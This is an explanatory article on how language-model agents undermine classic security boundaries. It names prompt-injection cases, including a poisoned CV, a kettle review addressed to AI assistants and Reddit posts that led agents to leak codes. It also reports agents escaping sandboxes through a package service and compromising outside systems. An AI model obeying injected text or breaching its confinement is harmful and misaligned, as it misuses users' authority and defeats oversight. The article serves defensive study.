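# Which classic software security boundaries assume that programs cannot understand content

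## What a security boundary checks, and where content comes in

A security boundary is a line in a computer system that data or actions may cross only if a stated rule allows it. Operating systems draw these lines between users' files and between running programs, and web browsers draw them between websites. Most of the rules depend on who is asking, where the data came from or what type of data it is, not on its content. For example, a server that denies a visitor access to the payroll file would still do so if the file contained only a shopping list.

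This mattered little while the programs on either side of the boundary could not understand text. Language models can understand text, and many now have tools for reading files, sending messages and browsing the web. A sentence in an e-mail can change what such a program does with its owner's data, even if every check along the way applies its rule correctly.

### The reference monitor

The standard account of a boundary comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even if one of them was malicious and could write programs for it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed to build on a *reference monitor*: the component that checks every request crossing a boundary against the rule. A request has three parts. A subject (a user, or a program running for one) asks to perform an operation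 (read, write, execute) on an object (a file, a device, another program). Anderson drew the rule as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, where each cell lists the permitted operations. If $M$ is the table, then

$$\text{allow}(s, o, r) = \text{yes} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r \in M[s, o]$$

for subject $s$, object $o$ and operation $r$. The symbol $o$ is only a name for the object. What the object says is not an argument of the function, so if someone replaces the file's contents with anything else, the answer stays the same. Real rules often take further arguments, such as the type of the data or a label that records its sensitivity. But somebody attached that label beforehand, and the monitor does not work it out by reading.

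Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. The last requirement favours simple checks. Looking up a name in a table takes a few instructions, while judging whether a letter is honest takes far more, and nobody knows how to test such a judgement completely.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor holds. Everything behind one wall gets the same protection. Two of their eight design principles come up often below. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions its job needs. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object.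 Saltzer and Schroeder add that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which becomes difficult with agents.

They knew that content could matter. One of their examples is a rule that allows access to a salary file only for salaries under $15,000, but they left that kind of protection to other researchers. Even this rule only compares a number with a threshold, so no part of the system has to understand the file.

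The *trusted computing base* is all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. It tends to be larger than its designers would like because, as Anderson explained, any programs that the system exempts from checking become part of the security apparatus too. His example was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or print anything, though, the program had to call the supervisor, the core of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off. While handling a user's request, the supervisor was in effect an extension of that user. It contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. The register worked as intended, but it did not confine the supervisor, where the weakness lay.

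### Agents, context and prompt injection

An *agent* is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task, together with the code that runs it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical job in which the agent finds mentions of an event in recent e-mails, summarises what happened and saves the summary to a file. The user writes one sentence, and the model turns it into a series of calls to search, retrieve and write.

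Everything that the model reads along the way arrives in its *context*, the single stream of text or images in which instructions and data come together. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the agent's next action as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}, \mathbf{M}_t)$$

where $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's request, $\mathbf{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier actions and what came back from them, and $\mathbf{M}_t$ is the agent's stored memory. (This $\mathbf{M}_t$ has nothing to do with Anderson's table.) The history includes web pages and messages that strangers wrote. It sits on the same side of the bar as the user's request, so either can shift the probability of the next action.

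*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that the agent takes as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a sentence addressed to the model in their CV. According to the post, current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agent applications, treats an attack's success as depending on both how the agent interprets the content and which controls its environment enforces.

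People want agents to act on things they find, so simply forbidding it would not suit them. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Text on the page has changed the task, probably in a way that pleases the user. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text that triggered the change came from and how far the change goes.

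Siu and colleagues consider an agent that deletes a particular file. If the authorised user wanted a clean-up, the deletion is legitimate. If a web page suggested it, the same call with the same file number is a violation. The subject, object and operation are identical, so a permission table or any other rule based only on those three gives the same result in both cases. Siu and colleagues say that to tell the cases apart, a system needs to know who is trusted, what objective the user authorised, what has happened so far and which information flows are permitted. They also define an ideal function that identifies which input led to a given action, but concede that a perfect version may not exist, because the answer would have to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. Saltzer and Schroeder's condition about the source of a request is therefore hard to apply here, since the operating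 system can identify the process that made the request but not the sentence that prompted it.

### The confused deputy

This kind of problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers had also made it collect usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it special permission to write in that directory.

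The company's billing records sat in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No check had malfunctioned. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own special permission, and could not specify which to use for which file. He used the term *confused deputy* for a program that ends up using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Tymshare first let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to use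 it. A customer would then give the compiler a token for the output file, and could not make it write to the billing records without a token for them.

Hardy's compiler did not understand content, so someone could misuse it only through the one slot in a command that took a file name. With an agent, any sentence in its context might serve the same purpose. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a paper on systems of several agents, describes the result: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." David C thinks the difference is one of kind, because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and they can only reduce the risk and limit the harm.

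Capabilities seem to give agents only partial protection. An agent without a token for the billing file cannot overwrite it, regardless of what it reads. The remaining risk comes from the tokens it does hold. Suppose it has one for the user's mailbox and another for a public web form. In a conventional program such as a compiler, fixed code determines which token is used for each output. The agent makes that choice each time from its context, which may include text written by a stranger.

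### Three assumptions about programs that read

A boundary that ignores the meaning of content assumes that the meaning has no effect its rule would need to catch. This assumption takes at least three forms, and a mechanism may depend on only one of them.

One assumption is that text which is not code is inert. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, worried about a near exception, "trap doors", which are pieces of hidden code that an accomplice could activate by typing a particular string of characters. That text could set off an action only because somebody had planted code that looked for it. Web browsers still rely on the same assumption. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, writes that what an element of a page can do depends on what the element is and where it comes from. A link can navigate and a form can submit its fields, but an element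 that only displays words can do neither. Once an agent reads the page, those words can cause a network request by persuading the agent to make one.

A different assumption is that a program will not seek out and use everything it can reach. Everyday practice relies on this for the programs that people run on their own behalf, although security theory never did, and Anderson's study starts from a user who will try everything. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that a borrowed program can exercise all the authority of the person who runs it, so the borrower needs "a certain amount of faith" in whoever supplied it. That faith is usually reasonable because the program has one job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how phones build on this. The developer of an Android app knows its fixed set of tasks, picks permissions to match and presents them to the user at installation.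 An agent has no fixed set of tasks and chooses its steps as it goes, so its plans can include spare permissions that a calculator app would never have used.

The remaining assumption is that information moves between compartments only when a person who understands it moves it. Saltzer and Schroeder considered systems that label data by compartment, for instance "pricing policy" and "new product line". Writing labelled data to a place without the matching label amounts to declassifying it, and they held that this should happen only after a person has judged the particular information harmless. They called finding a systematic way to include that judgement a research topic. Many systems just assume that a person is involved. Someone with a bank statement in one browser tab and a stranger's website in another can copy figures across, and the browser relies on them to decide whether that is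 safe. According to Iqbal, the web's checks assume that the user performs each action and sees each page. An agent asked to compare the two tabs moves the information itself, and no person has to review it.

### The component that sees both sides

The danger comes from a change in a component on the near side of the boundary. This component has permission to read content from the far side because nobody expected it to act on that content. The hostile program on the far side usually stays as confined as before.

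The browser is the clearest case. Its same-origin policy keeps one website from reading another's pages, but the browser itself handles the pages of both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, observe that an agent built into the browser may need to see both sites' pages to be useful. If it can see them and also act on them, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The hostile site still can't read the other site's pages directly, but it can try to manipulate an agent that can. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at the edge of the agent's environment, makes a similar point about sandboxes (restricted environments for running untrusted programs). Isolation limits where an agent's effects can reach but does not control what the agent does with the access it has.

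Christodorescu and colleagues say that the model already belongs to the trusted computing base in many systems. They consider this a problem because a model's guarantees are only probabilistic. If a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can work on the other 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by an overlapping group of researchers, argues that designers must treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it. The two positions are compatible, since the earlier paper describes existing systems and the later one recommends how to build them. Anderson's test still helps distinguish systems that trust the model from those that don't. An agent that can cross the boundary without being checked is part of the security apparatus, even if the design document calls it something else.

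All of this suggests three questions to put to any mechanism:

1. What does the rule decide on?
2. Which component does it leave unrestrained?
3. Does the guarantee survive if that component reads and acts, that is, if the meaning of the data it handles can change what it does?

The memory register, in the general form that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, holds a starting address and a length. The rule checks a number, the address that a program is trying to use. The unrestrained component is the supervisor, which sets the register. As long as the supervisor is ordinary code that ignores the content of users' data, the guarantee holds even when the confined program is a very capable language model, because no text that the model reads can widen the range of addresses. If the supervisor is instead an agent that takes requests in English, the guarantee is only as reliable as that agent's judgement.

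Hardy's compiler is a different case. The rule checked the compiler's permission and the file's directory, but did not restrict what the compiler did within SYSX. That guarantee had already failed with a component that only passed along a file name. Some boundaries that agents now cross were weak to begin with, so the model is not to blame for every failure.

### Crossings with an attacker and without one

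Most research on agent security assumes an adversary. In *Kairos*, for example, the attacker controls something the agent reads while it works, such as a web page, a file in a code repository or an incoming message. The boundary crossing starts from text written to make the agent leak data or change something with its own privileges.

An agent can also cross a boundary because something on the other side is useful for its task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident of this kind at OpenAI, in which no outside attacker directed the agents. They were working on internal training and evaluation tasks with some of the model's safeguards switched off. OpenAI had put the runs in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but all of them could reach a shared service for fetching software packages. The agents used this service to communicate with one another and reach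 the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

The package service looks much like Hardy's compiler. It had its own network access and used it for clients that had none, without needing to understand anything. It was the agents that understood, and they found a use for whatever they could reach. So the assumption that failed was that programs don't seek things out, and the assumption that text is inert played little part.

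The distinction affects the choice of defence. If there are no hostile instructions, a filter that looks for them can't help, and neither can a system that tracks which text came from strangers, because the only text is the operator's own task. A check on the action itself applies in both cases, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to block prohibited actions whatever their cause. But someone has to state the prohibition in terms that a monitor can check. When an agent's task is given in English and changes as the work goes on, the paper considers it an open problem to show that the formal rule matches what the user meant.

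## Keeping instructions apart from data

Data is inert unless a program runs it as code. Conventional programs have done this by accident many times, and engineers responded with separate protections for memory, databases and web pages. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the same failure from the buffer overflows of the 1990s through the SQL injection of the 2000s to prompt injection. In each case, control and data shared one channel with no structural boundary between them. The older problems have established fixes, but the paper lists the fix for prompt injection as open.

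### Memory that a program can write or run

A running program keeps its machine code and its data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, the program copies input into a space that is too small, and the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. Sometimes that includes the address where the processor will continue. An attacker can then direct the processor to the input, which runs as code.

The operating system divides memory into fixed-size blocks called pages and keeps permissions for each one. Under write-or-execute protection, often written W⊕X, a page may be writable or executable but never both. The program's code goes into executable pages that the program cannot change, and input goes into writable pages that the processor will not run. Whenever the processor fetches an instruction, it checks the page's permission, regardless of what the page contains. If the page is not executable,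 the processor hands control to the operating system, which normally ends the program. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* that all major operating systems adopted this kind of protection more than 20 years ago.

Attackers found a way around W⊕X that doesn't require running their own code. In return-oriented programming, the overflow plants a list of addresses, each pointing to a fragment of code already in the program. The processor runs these fragments in order. They are all in executable pages, so running them doesn't violate W⊕X. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this gap but still calls W⊕X foundational. A later protection, control-flow integrity, narrows the gap by restricting where a program may jump.

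W⊕X also covers only machine code. A Python script is data to the processor, so the interpreter can read it from a non-executable page and carry out its instructions. Similarly, a language model's prompt sits in a non-executable page while the processor runs the fixed arithmetic that computes the next token. An injected sentence can therefore change what an agent does without ever running as machine code.

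### Queries parsed before the value arrives

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a shop lets customers look up orders by surname, and a careless developer pastes the surname directly into the text of an SQL query. A quotation mark in the "surname" can end the quoted value early, and the database then parses the rest of the surname as part of the command.

With a prepared statement, the application first sends the query with a placeholder for the surname. The database parses this into a fixed instruction to find the rows of the orders table whose surname column equals a value supplied later. The application then sends the surname, and the database compares it with the stored names. Because parsing is already finished, the database treats any SQL commands in the surname as text and finds no matching name.

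The protection is complete for the slots it covers, but a slot can hold only a value. If customers can choose which column to sort by, the developer has to build that part of the query another way. The protection also works only if developers use it. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, and after a decade of data leaks, better defaults made it rare on websites. But Iqbal notes that MITRE, a US research organisation, placed it in the top two of its 2025 ranking of dangerous software weaknesses. Both may be right, because the ranking covers software of all kinds, but SQL injection is clearly still a problem despite a sound fix.

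### Escaping and sanitising web pages

The web version of this problem is *cross-site scripting*, in which text submitted by one visitor runs as a script in another visitor's browser, with the site's authority. Escaping prevents this by replacing the characters that have a special meaning in HTML. For example, a "less than" sign normally opens a tag, so the server replaces it with a code that the browser displays as a "less than" sign.

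Escaping everything is too strict for sites that want to let visitors use bold type or links. These sites use a sanitiser, which parses the submitted HTML, keeps the elements and attributes on an allowlist and removes everything else, most importantly scripts.

Escaping and sanitising both depend on how the browser parses the text. Escaping that is correct between two tags may be wrong inside a script or a link address, where other characters are special. A sanitiser has to parse HTML exactly as the browser will, because any difference may let a script through. Developers can find and fix these bugs, but neither method was meant to handle instructions to the reader written in ordinary language.

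### A product review that passes every check

Suppose a shop's page for a kettle carries a four-sentence review in plain English. The first three sentences describe how fast the kettle boils and how the handle feels. In the fourth, the reviewer asks any AI assistant that reads the page to do something with the shopper's account that the shopper never requested.

The shop stores the review through a prepared statement, so the database treats all four sentences as a value. The sanitiser finds no markup to remove. Escaping might convert an apostrophe, which the browser converts back. On the shopper's computer, the text sits in non-executable memory while the browser displays it. Every defence works correctly, and a person who reads the last sentence would probably find it odd and scroll on.

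Now the shopper asks an agent to compare kettles and buy the best one. The fourth sentence enters the agent's context along with the shopper's request. If the model follows it, the agent acts with the shopper's login. Iqbal describes this as a form of cross-site scripting that sanitising cannot catch, because the text gets the agent to take the same actions that the sanitiser prevents scripts from taking. Iqbal also cites cases in which hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments have already led deployed agents to leak one-time login codes and credit card numbers.

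If the shop removed every sentence that gives an order, it would also cut advice from the many honest reviews that tell people to descale the kettle every month or buy the larger model. David C warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase them. A filter that can tell a helpful order from a harmful one has to understand the review, so it would be a language model or something close to one, and an attacker could try to fool it too.

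### Why a model has no prepared statement

A prepared statement depends on SQL's exact grammatical rules for where a command ends, which let the database finish reading the command before the value arrives. English has no such rules, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* adds that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

A prompt template resembles a prepared statement only in the developer's file, where fixed text surrounds a gap for, say, a retrieved document. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines applications that build prompts this way, using a template engine also common on websites. The software fills the gap before the model runs, so the model receives one flat stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has to infer which parts carry authority. HTML escaping can stop a document from forging a tag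 made of angle brackets, but it leaves the kettle review's fourth sentence unchanged.

David C also begins by accepting that prompt injection looks like SQL injection, since in both cases a system carries out something it should only have processed. But a database engine already distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that distinction. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritize instructions, or marking which parts are data, adds the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it.

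He worries mainly that developers who take prompt injection for another kind of SQL injection will expect a fix that closes the hole, and may deploy an agent on that basis. He advises them to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and to avoid language models where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also likes a rule from an online exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes text from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. An agent that had read the kettle reviews could then do no more than an anonymous reviewer could, which would make it safe but unable to buy the kettle.

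*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* puts prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection. It disagrees with David C about this classification, but both sources recommend enforcing limits outside the model. David C says that total mitigation may never come, but his reasoning doesn't prove that a model can never learn to separate instructions from data reliably. How well models do this in practice has to be measured.

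### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues begin with a case that involves no attacker. They told a small model, Phi-3, to act as an e-mail client, summarise some messages and ignore any requests inside them. One message, about a team event, included a request to send back a confirmation, and the model called the function for sending e-mail.

To define what went wrong, they treat a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a *probe* $x$, a short string that reads like a task of its own. The separation score compares the model's output when the probe is among the data with its output when the probe is among the instructions:

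$$\text{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ, the plus sign joins two strings, and the average is taken over tasks, data and probes drawn from a distribution $p$. A model that just joined its two inputs into one string would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues use a proxy based on probes whose answers would hardly ever appear by chance. In one example, the task is to judge the mood of a business report, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score counts only the cases in which the model answers the probe when it is placed in the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the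 model does not answer the same probe when it is placed in the data.

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models, now old, on 9,160 such examples. With plain prompts, the scores ran from 13.3% for Phi-3 to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, with GPT-4 at 20.8% and GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. Larger models in a family tended to do worse. The researchers suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, while large ones manage both. A carefully chosen prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Further training (fine-tuning) raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But these models then answered only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%, so some of the gain made them less useful.

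The score has two weaknesses as a security measure. It shows that the position of a probe changes the output, but not that a probe among the data has no effect. It also averages over probes from a fixed distribution, whereas an attacker looks for the most effective one. GPT-4 scored 95.3% and still answered hundreds of probes that it should have ignored.

### Teaching a model to respect the line

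The simplest way to separate instructions from data is to put delimiters, which are special strings, before and after the untrusted text. Another method, the *instruction hierarchy*, ranks each part of the context by its role. The developer's system prompt outranks the user's message, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it. Developers train the model on examples until it usually behaves this way. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only inside blocks marked by particular tokens, and Meta SecAlign applies related training to a general-purpose model that can also drive agents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

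Their weakness may come partly from how models represent roles. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal state, which role it assigned to each token. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the tags in place, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the tags and 85% when they tagged the whole conversation as the user's words, so the style of the text had more influence than the tags.

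They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion about roles was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. If this holds generally, an attacker has little need to forge a tag, because text that sounds like the user gets much of the user's authority.

*ASIDE* (2025) tries to mark data in a way that text cannot imitate. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data tokens, so the same word enters the model as one vector in an instruction and as another in a document. An attacker who controls only the words cannot undo the rotation. Models built this way separated instructions from data better than ordinary models, even without dedicated safety training. The rotation is closer to a permission bit than any delimiter is, but the model still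 has to learn from examples how to treat rotated tokens, whereas a processor's response to a permission bit is fixed in hardware.

### Attackers who know the defence

Developers usually test such defences against a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests are a poor measure of how well a defence resists an attacker who studies it and adjusts. They took 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output), and attacked each with whichever of four methods seemed most likely to work. Three were automated, and repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 people.

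Three of the defences work through the prompt alone. RPO is aimed mainly at jailbreaks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching mainly at prompt injection. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

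Training did not help much. Meta SecAlign reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks on AgentDojo. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ in every case they tried, most often with text that imitated the system's own instructions. This fits what Ye and colleagues later found about roles. Separate detectors trained to recognise injections did little better. Three of the four let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the most resistant, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks didn't look harmful, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary material.

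The attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see the detector's confidence score after each try. A stranger on the web may lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and did not measure how hard it was. They also warn against comparing their percentages across defences, since the tests differed. Even so, the gap between 2% and 96% for the same model on the same benchmark is a good reason to distrust any low figure from a fixed set of attacks.

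### Current rates

Developers have since trained their models much more intensively, often against automated attackers that learn. OpenAI built one called GPT-Red, which found a successful indirect injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than the automated search, collectively succeeding in every scenario in a selected subset, while the search succeeded in 69%.

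How often an attacker may try matters a great deal. The news site VentureBeat reported on the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that Anthropic published in February 2026. In one setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt the figure had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts were independent, each with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

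$$1-(1-p)^n$$

which for $p = 0.178$ reaches 98% after only 20 attempts. The observed rise was slower, so some scenarios seem to have resisted almost everything while others gave way quickly.

Later models did better. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that the related model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

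OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, which come from the user, from indirect attacks, which are in material an agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the figures from an August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Direct attacks on the flagship model, Sol, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, roughly 75 times as often. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against the cheapest model, Luna, at 2.94%.

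These percentages come from attempts in the developers' own test environments. An agent's chance of being breached in real use also depends on how many of the pages it reads contain an attack, how good those attacks are and what the agent can do.

### Would a robust enough model be sufficient?

Falling attack success rates strengthen the case for relying on the model itself. Controls outside the model take engineering effort, can slow an agent down and sometimes block what the user wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges these drawbacks and agrees that defences inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, but rejects those defences as the only boundary.

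It replies that instructions in ordinary language depend on context, so a model that decides what an instruction authorises will sometimes be wrong, even without an attacker. An explicit rule sets a limit that doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. It adds that a model can behave differently each time it runs, and even with the randomness switched off, an attacker can alter the input until the model produces a forbidden action. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but attackers can optimise one part of an attack against the first model and another against the guard.

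The paper also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation inside a model, though the figures from 2026 make this look less obvious than those from 2025 did. A defender of robust models could add that companies let people handle money even though people aren't perfectly reliable either. But OpenAI seems to side with the paper. In a statement that Iqbal quotes, the company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams on the web.

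The acceptable failure rate seems to depend on what the agent can do. For an agent that only summarises kettle reviews, a rate of 0.41% is probably acceptable, since the worst result is a bad summary. The same rate is much more worrying if the agent has access to a bank account. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine memory protection built on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. Few engineers would accept such a bit, even if it worked 99.6% of the time, if a rule that always holds were available.

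Often nobody has yet stated such a rule in terms that a monitor can check, which is the weak point of the paper's position. The paper cites designs that combine the two approaches, such as CaMeL, where the model writes a plan and an interpreter checks each step against a policy, so it doesn't require developers to choose between them.

### What separation would leave unsolved

Even if someone built a model that never followed instructions found in data, it would be too restrictive, because users often want an agent to act on what it finds, as with the linked GitLab issues. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore looks for a more selective approach that would first identify new instructions in the data and then decide whether the agent should follow them.

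Conventional systems face a similar choice when they load new code while running, and they usually put it behind a further boundary. A web page, for instance, can use a content security policy to restrict which scripts it loads. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a browser can identify the address a script came from, whereas the source of an instruction in an agent's context is hard to establish. Agents also have no dependable sandbox for an instruction once they have accepted it.

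Even where a complete ban would be acceptable, data could still mislead an agent. Suppose the kettle review contains no request, only a false statement that the manufacturer has recalled the product. An agent that perfectly separates instructions from data would treat the statement as information, and might therefore buy a different kettle. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions another route through tool arguments, the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice on which someone has changed the account number, the agent has to take the number from the invoice to do what the user asked.

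Return-oriented programming is a rough precedent because the attacker also supplies only data, and code that the system already trusts does the damage. Ordinary software can also act on false data. For example, a prepared statement will store a wrong account number as readily as a right one. But a programmer has fixed in advance what each value can affect, so a payment program uses the account number to address a payment and for little else. An agent may change its whole plan because of one sentence about a recall, which would be reasonable if the sentence were true.

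## The same-origin policy when an agent reads the page

A shopper reading kettle reviews on a shop's website may have a bank's website open in another tab. The shop's site cannot read the bank's page because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. *Same Origin Policy*, a page from W3C, the web's main standards body, explains that the policy is intended to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones. An agent that can see both tabs may carry data from one to the other, and the policy has no rule for that.

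### Comparing two addresses

An *origin* is the scheme, host name and port of a web address, taken together as one identity. The scheme is the part before the colon, usually http or https. The host name identifies the server, and the port is a number that distinguishes services on the same server. If an address leaves the port out, the browser assumes 80 for http and 443 for https. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page $w$ as

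$$o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w),\ \text{host}(w),\ \text{port}(w))$$

When the browser loads a page, it gives the page's scripts the page's origin. If a script on page $w_k$ tries to access data that belongs to page $w_s$, the browser allows it only if both pages have the same origin, $o(w_k) = o(w_s)$. The table shows what happens when scripts on various pages try to read a shopper's account page at `https://shop.example/account`.

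| Page that runs the script | Difference in origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `https://shop.example/reviews` | none | allowed |
| `https://shop.example:443/account` | none, since 443 is the default | allowed |
| `http://shop.example/account` | scheme (and default port) | refused |
| `https://www.shop.example/account` | host name | refused |
| `https://shop.example:8443/account` | port | refused |

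*Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter of Berkeley's CS 161 textbook, describes the check as string matching. The browser would refuse the last three scripts even if the account page were blank.

The first row matters for agents because the reviews and the account details have the same origin, although strangers write the reviews. In *The Web Origin Concept*, the standard that defines origins, Barth (2011) gives the example of a university that hosts every student's website under one host name, so that all the students share an origin. Barth calls this coarseness partly a historical artefact. Browsers can't easily fix this by withholding a privilege from one page, because that page can usually get the privilege through another page in the same origin.

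Within an origin, a file's type determines its authority. An HTML document has the full authority of its origin, so its scripts can reach everything there. An image is passive and has none. A site can therefore accept pictures from strangers at fairly low risk, as long as it serves them as pictures. Barth warns designers of new browser features not to grant authority to content regardless of its type, because existing sites rely on the restriction. An agent that obeys a sentence in a photograph or a review does more or less what Barth warns against.

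### What the policy permits

The rules vary between browser features. In Barth's summary, a page generally may not read information from another origin, but it may embed content from that origin and send information to it.

A page can embed images, video, scripts and whole pages from other sites. It shows another site's page in a *frame*, a rectangle within its own layout. The user sees both pages, but neither page can read the other. Similarly, web.dev's *Same origin policy* explains that a page can display an image from another site, but the browser stops the page's scripts from retrieving the image's data. The policy therefore depends on a difference between displaying content and reading it.

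A page has to be able to send requests to other sites because following a link to another site sends one. The browser may attach the user's cookies for that site, which are stored data that keep the user logged in. The reply then contains the user's data, and PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* gives this as the reason the policy is necessary. Without the policy, a malicious page could request the user's webmail and read the reply.

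Even if the malicious page cannot read the response, its request still takes effect and can, for example, change a user's delivery address. This attack is called *cross-site request forgery*, and websites need a separate defence against it, such as a secret value in each form that an outside page cannot know.

People can also copy and paste data between sites. Wang and colleagues distinguish this "manual flow" from an "automated flow", in which software moves the data without the user's explicit involvement. The same-origin policy restricts only automated flows.

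### A separate process for each site

A browser's origin check is only as reliable as the code that performs it. Browsers split their work between a privileged *browser process*, which handles files, cookies and the network, and *renderer processes*, which draw pages and run their scripts. Chrome once let pages from different sites share a renderer process. *Site Isolation* (Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains why this was no longer safe. An attacker who exploited a renderer bug might control the whole process, including the other site's data. Attacks such as Spectre could also leak data from a process's memory through side effects of how the processor works.

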